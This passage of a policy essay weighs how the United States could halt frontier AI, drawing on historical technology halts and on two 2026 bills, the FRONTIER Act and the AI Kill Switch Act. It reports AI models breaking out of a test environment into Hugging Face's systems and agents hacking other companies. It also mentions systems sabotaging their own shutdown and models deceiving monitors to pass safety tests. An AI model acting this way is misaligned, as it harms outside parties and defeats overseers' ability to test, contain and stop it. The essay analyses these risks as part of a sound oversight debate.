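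- Geoengineering to cool the planet, worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power in some countries, worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid pandemic.

Most of this value would have gone to society at large. According to AI Impacts, the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted much temptation is uncertainty over who could have captured the value. A vaccine company, for instance, might not have earned more by finishing two months earlier. The halts covered here are better evidence on that point, since Boeing had more than 4,000 of the grounded model in production or on order.

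AI Impacts also found that blocking the use of a technology slows its development, because builders lose the chance to learn and cut costs. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* treats American nuclear power as an example of regulation stopping one industry while the rest of society carried on. In its hypothetical, someone in 1978 is told that the country will build no new nuclear plants until 2023. The claim is true only of reactors ordered after 1978, and orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the example overstates regulators' role.

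Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need proper study. Most of those in his Verfassungsblog essay are military or state projects, such as radiological weapons and a Soviet computer network. He finds that restraint by one country was easier when a technology took many uncertain steps to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Medicines and airliners mostly lack these features, since they earn money and many companies make them, yet governments have restrained both. Maas's conditions better explain why projects end without a regulator's intervention than why governments succeed in restraining commercial products.

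Harrison studied protests, spending only a few hours on each case, and warns that he may have missed important facts. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. His ranges give the number of percentage points by which he thinks protest raised the chance of an outcome:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 points |
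| Europe's halt on new genetically modified (GM) crops, late 1990s | 30–50 points |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 points |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 points |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 points |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 points |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 points |

Harrison's confidence intervals are his own judgements rather than the output of a statistical model, but they are still useful for comparing the cases. His estimates for giving up nuclear weapons and for international rules on CFCs are among the lowest, and influences such as American diplomacy and scientific advice also mattered in those cases. European approvals of GM crops stopped without any disaster involving the crops, which supports the view that restraint does not require visible harm. Harrison set aside Boeing's supersonic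 airliner because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than protest, which fits the evidence on why Congress stopped funding it.

### Can so few cases support a rule?

All ten cases in the table are American, and most were included because people remember them, which is a serious objection to any general rule drawn from them. Even a random sample of this size would prove little. If 35 per cent of all successful halts lacked a control point, seven picked at random would still all have one about 5 per cent of the time.

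The American experience may also be unusual. Courts in the United States readily overturn badly explained orders, and free speech law helped to end the encryption controls. Attitudes differ even between neighbouring countries; for example, AI Impacts notes that building a nuclear plant is much more acceptable in France than in Italy.

It is also easy to draw different lessons from the same analogy. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers treat the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, mostly as a warning. Some also cite it as proof that radical ideas can briefly get a serious hearing.

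Even a few cases can refute a rule. One halt that held without restart terms shows that such terms are not always necessary. Comparisons within a case provide stronger evidence because many other conditions stay the same. The Interior Department stopped the same number of rigs twice in 2010, and the main difference was how well it explained its decision. Concorde could fly to Washington in 1976 but not to New York, because the federal government ran Washington's airport and a local authority ran New York's.

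Such comparisons are least useful for judging the effect of foreign rivalry. If a government decides against a halt because it fears falling behind, there is no halt to study, and often no public record of the decision. Trump's rejection of the draft AI order in May 2026 is unusual because he gave his reason. Any list of halts therefore understates the effect of rivalry by an unknown amount.

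## Whether frontier AI meets these conditions

American officials can easily find the leading AI developers, and in June 2026 they got one to switch off its best models within a day. But no law clearly lets officials keep a model off the market for months against its developer's will, and they have no accepted test for deciding when to end a halt.

### Legal power

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Congress has not agreed on a framework for AI, so only state laws and general statutes apply. The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover Anthropic's models. *GOVERNING AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an approval system for AI would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that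 doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance.

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would let the government halt AI models. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The details below come mainly from the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

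| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary |
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those trained with over $100 million of computing and earning at least $500 million a year |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | An incident such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
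| What an order can restrict | Development, release and internal use | Operation of the system, in part or completely |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would avoid several faults of earlier halts. Each order would have to state what must change before it is lifted, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company had met those terms or the risk had passed. A company could apply for release and get an answer within 14 days. Neither the 1973 supersonic rule nor the June letter to Anthropic had similar provisions. An order would also normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming its product.

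The secretary could issue a first order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger left no time, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times with new findings each time. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the company could ask for a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The bill would create a stop order but would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

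The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received, because the Commerce Department could again say it was keeping a model from foreign spies. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is another weakness because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing.

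The November 2026 elections improved the chances of such laws but did not guarantee them. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. To override a presidential veto, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of Trump's AI task force, warned that Congress could write rules that "kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

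The sponsors also disagree about state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own safety rules on developers. Trahan now wants to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before new members take their seats in January, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders plans to go much further and seek a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts a lot of oversight in 2027 but says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that he thinks Trump could still change his mind.

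### Few developers, many copies

Frontier AI has two good control points, the companies that develop it and the chips they use. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of these companies run their best models on servers they control, so an order to one company can cut off every user of those models. They also depend heavily on advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

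The United States already restricts chip exports to China, with mixed results. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres, a loophole that the department did not address until November. Officials had the legal power to control these exports but did not always want to use it. They have no comparable power over an American company that buys chips to use in the United States.

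Open-weight models weaken both control points. They trail the best closed models by about four months, and nobody can recall them once they have been downloaded. If the government used the FRONTIER Act to halt a closed model with a 45-day provisional order followed by one 90-day final order, the halt would last almost four and a half months. An open-weight model of similar ability could appear before it ended. The halt could still be worthwhile, because software companies would have four more months to repair flaws that the model could exploit. Anthropic first released Mythos to a small group for the same reason.

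The FRONTIER Act could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's parameters if officials acted in time. The Kill Switch Act would do little about open models, because it applies to companies that run a system for outside users and earn large sums from it. Shutting down one such company would leave everyone else's copies of an open model running.

### Hazards before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Two of them, one not yet released, broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to solve a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation*.

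A requirement for approval before release would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI was still testing the model. Developers have to run a model to find out what it can do. They may give it tools and reward it for completing tasks during training, and ask it to do dangerous things during testing.

Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, might not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, but the secretary would have had to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company does not obviously meet that standard, though officials could have argued that the same models might do something worse next.

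In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that the system had done what its operators directed it to do, and that a government shutdown power was very unlikely to stop such intrusions immediately. He is probably right about the shutdown power, because a fast attack could do most of its damage before officials learned of it and issued an order. But OpenAI had not told its models to attack Hugging Face. The incident is a stronger argument for inspecting the places where developers train and test dangerous models than for a shutdown power. OpenAI called its test environment highly isolated, but no federal agency was responsible for checking.

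Mark and Scher suggest copying the rule that reactors must have features to prevent accidents. For AI, such features could include cutting a model off from outside networks and preventing anyone from taking its parameters. A regulator could also let a developer test a new model with limited tools and access before approving wider use, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Sequoyah plant run at 5 per cent of full power.

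### Harm that people can trace

Anthropic has also reported that its agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. These incidents were much easier to trace than the harm from leaded petrol, because the developers could identify which models were responsible. House Democratic committee leaders have since asked five AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of discovering them.

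No AI incident has yet killed many people, unlike the poisonings that led to the 1938 drug law and the crashes that grounded the 737 MAX. Even so, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This may not mean that they support halts, because some were probably thinking of jobs, privacy or electricity bills, which call for different laws.

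A disaster would make a law much easier to pass. Mark and Scher warn that acting after an AI disaster may be too late, because people might not be able to recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than they are. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Specialists disagree about how likely such a disaster is. But a government can learn from a disaster only if it can still pass laws afterward, so even people who think the risk is small have some reason to act early.

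### No equivalent of a drug trial

Regulators, companies and outside scientists have not agreed on a test for AI safety comparable to the clinical trials they accept for drugs.

Rare failures are part of the difficulty, because they matter when millions of people use a model. Suppose evaluators make 10,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. They can then be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with no more than about three such requests in 10,000. If users make a million dangerous requests a day, up to about 300 could still succeed. Real attackers are harder to guard against, because they keep changing their requests until something works. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

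A model may also behave differently during a test than it does in use. Both bills count a model deceiving or evading its monitors as a serious incident, but a model that could do this might also use deception to pass a safety test.

The executive order of June 2026 called for a government benchmark of dangerous capability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, even though the order rules one out. The benchmark can identify models that need close attention but is less useful for judging whether a company's safeguards will work.

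The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the testing to private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh the risks that remained. Organisations would propose their own tests and methods when applying for a licence. Two of them could use different approved methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, which would give developers a reason to hire the more lenient one. To prevent this, the bill would require the organisations to be independent of the AI industry. They could also lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

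Congress can require evidence of safety before a perfect test exists. It did so for drugs in 1938, a decade before the British streptomycin trial that historians often call the first modern randomised trial. A legal requirement can encourage people to develop better tests. But until they do, an AI regulator would have to guess more often than the FDA does, and each guess would be harder to defend in court.

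### The case for licensing

Licensing would make developers show that a model is safe before using or selling it. Developers know the most about their models and can best afford the tests. Licensing would also hold competitors to the same standard, so a company that spent longer on safety would be less likely to lose customers to one that did not.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept such a system. In their view, the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its parameters. Even if courts treated restrictions on releasing a model as limits on speech, they might uphold the restrictions if developers could challenge a refusal through fair procedures. Mark and Scher see slow rule-making as a bigger obstacle. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, and developers may release several new models in that time.

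Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the history of the FDA's reputation, and Carson Ezell studied the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on required experiments, and they find several ways in which frontier AI is a poor fit:

- The product is hard to define. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but developers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
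- Nobody can list all the possible harms or estimate their probabilities, whereas drug regulators usually know what kinds of injury to look for.
- Harm can spread from one system to others, while a bad pill mostly harms the person who takes it.
- One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it is unclear who should apply for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing, which they think could become more practical with better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation. Lawmakers can partly solve the problem of definition. The FRONTIER Act, for example, extends orders to modified models and counts major changes as new releases that need a risk assessment. But better drafting cannot remove uncertainty about the harms, so Carpenter and Ezell's analysis supports starting with compulsory reporting and outside inspection, which would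 help officials learn what to test for. A dangerous model could still arrive before officials have learned enough.

Thierer raised a different objection, telling Reason that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing to be safer. The article also argues that years of approvals and paperwork held back America's commercial drone industry. The first complaint is weaker than the second, because air travel has become much safer over the decades under minimum standards. Any licensing system would delay some useful models, and as with delayed drugs, the people who would have benefited might never know it.

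### What a halt would cost

Stopping one new AI model causes the public little disruption, because people can use older models or a competitor's. A halt to all new frontier models would also leave the existing ones running, much as the NRC let most reactors keep operating after Three Mile Island. Withdrawing a model that businesses already rely on would cause more disruption. Anadolu reports that the Kill Switch Act would let the government require developers to move services that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. Customers would then have a substitute, which is what made earlier halts bearable.

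The companies and their investors have much more to lose. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days in November 2026, after its chief executive resigned over a personal scandal with links to China. He was soon reinstated, but the fall showed how much money investors have at stake in AI. A long halt to frontier training would reduce chip sales, which would probably hurt Nvidia more than a change of chief executive.

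Large profits also make fines less effective. If a model earned its developer $10 billion a year in profit, the company would make more money by continuing to sell it and paying a fine of $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, than by withdrawing it. The FRONTIER Act's fines are smaller for a single violation. But wilful violations would also be a crime, and executives would find criminal liability harder to treat as a business expense.

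### What the companies want

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused parts of their training and testing that summer after incidents involving their models. These pauses suggest that the companies take the danger seriously, but each company could decide for itself when to resume, as the Ethyl Corporation did with leaded petrol in 1926.

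Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Aviation leaders wanted federal certification in 1926, but they expected it to help them sell more flights. AI developers could have a similar motive, since a trusted licence would reassure customers and keep out smaller competitors. Congress can test how serious the developers are by proposing rules that would be expensive for the largest companies.

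On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's current term for AI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight: companies are to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and create an independent board committee to supervise the work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have the team and auditor in place by the end of 2026. They are also to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then.

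The accord is useful because it covers training as well as release, but it is voluntary, and none of its four layers requires a company to stop work on a dangerous model. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Arnold & Porter note that a company that broke its promises could face claims that it had deceived customers or investors. That threat is weaker than the pressure on nuclear utilities to follow the advice of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because the NRC could close their plants. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

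### The rivalry with China

Trump's main argument against slowing down is that America would lose its lead. McQue reports that in September he told technology executives that the race would have a winner and a loser and that he wanted America to stay ahead. A lead in AI could matter for military power as well as sales, so this concern is more serious than the fear of losing airliner sales to Concorde. Congress could apply the same safety rules to Chinese models sold in the United States, but it could not control what Chinese companies build in China.

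The administration's decisions weaken this argument. It approved chip sales that would have helped Chinese developers catch up, while refusing to slow American developers. Members of both parties in Congress now want stricter controls, and an updated bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If such controls slowed China, the United States could pause dangerous projects with less risk of losing its lead. But the controls could also encourage China to develop its own chips and make it less willing to cooperate.

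In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI needs safety measures, according to iDNES.cz, and their governments planned further talks. This does not commit either country to stop anything. A joint limit would also require each side to check what the other was doing. Tracking chips may help, because developers need large numbers of them and data centres are hard to hide. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Inspectors could use similar methods to monitor an agreement, if both governments let them.

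### If the rivalry eased

If China and the United States agreed to slow down together and could check that both were complying, Trump would lose his main argument for letting American companies race ahead. But he also thinks the danger is exaggerated and that regulation could ruin the industry, so Congress would still have to persuade him or override his veto. Each American developer would also still have a reason to resist slowing down unless a law or agreement bound its competitors.

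Open-weight models would become easier to control, because Chinese companies make many of the best ones and China could stop those companies from publishing more capable models. But neither government could recall existing copies or prevent developers in other countries from improving them.

There would still be no accepted safety test, so the two governments could not easily agree on when to let development resume. They could instead limit something simple, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. The FAA made a similar choice in 1973, when it set a speed limit because it could not set a noise limit. Inspectors could enforce a computing limit without knowing whether a particular model was safe. But the limit would block some harmless models and, like the speed limit, could stay in force for decades because nobody had decided what should replace it.
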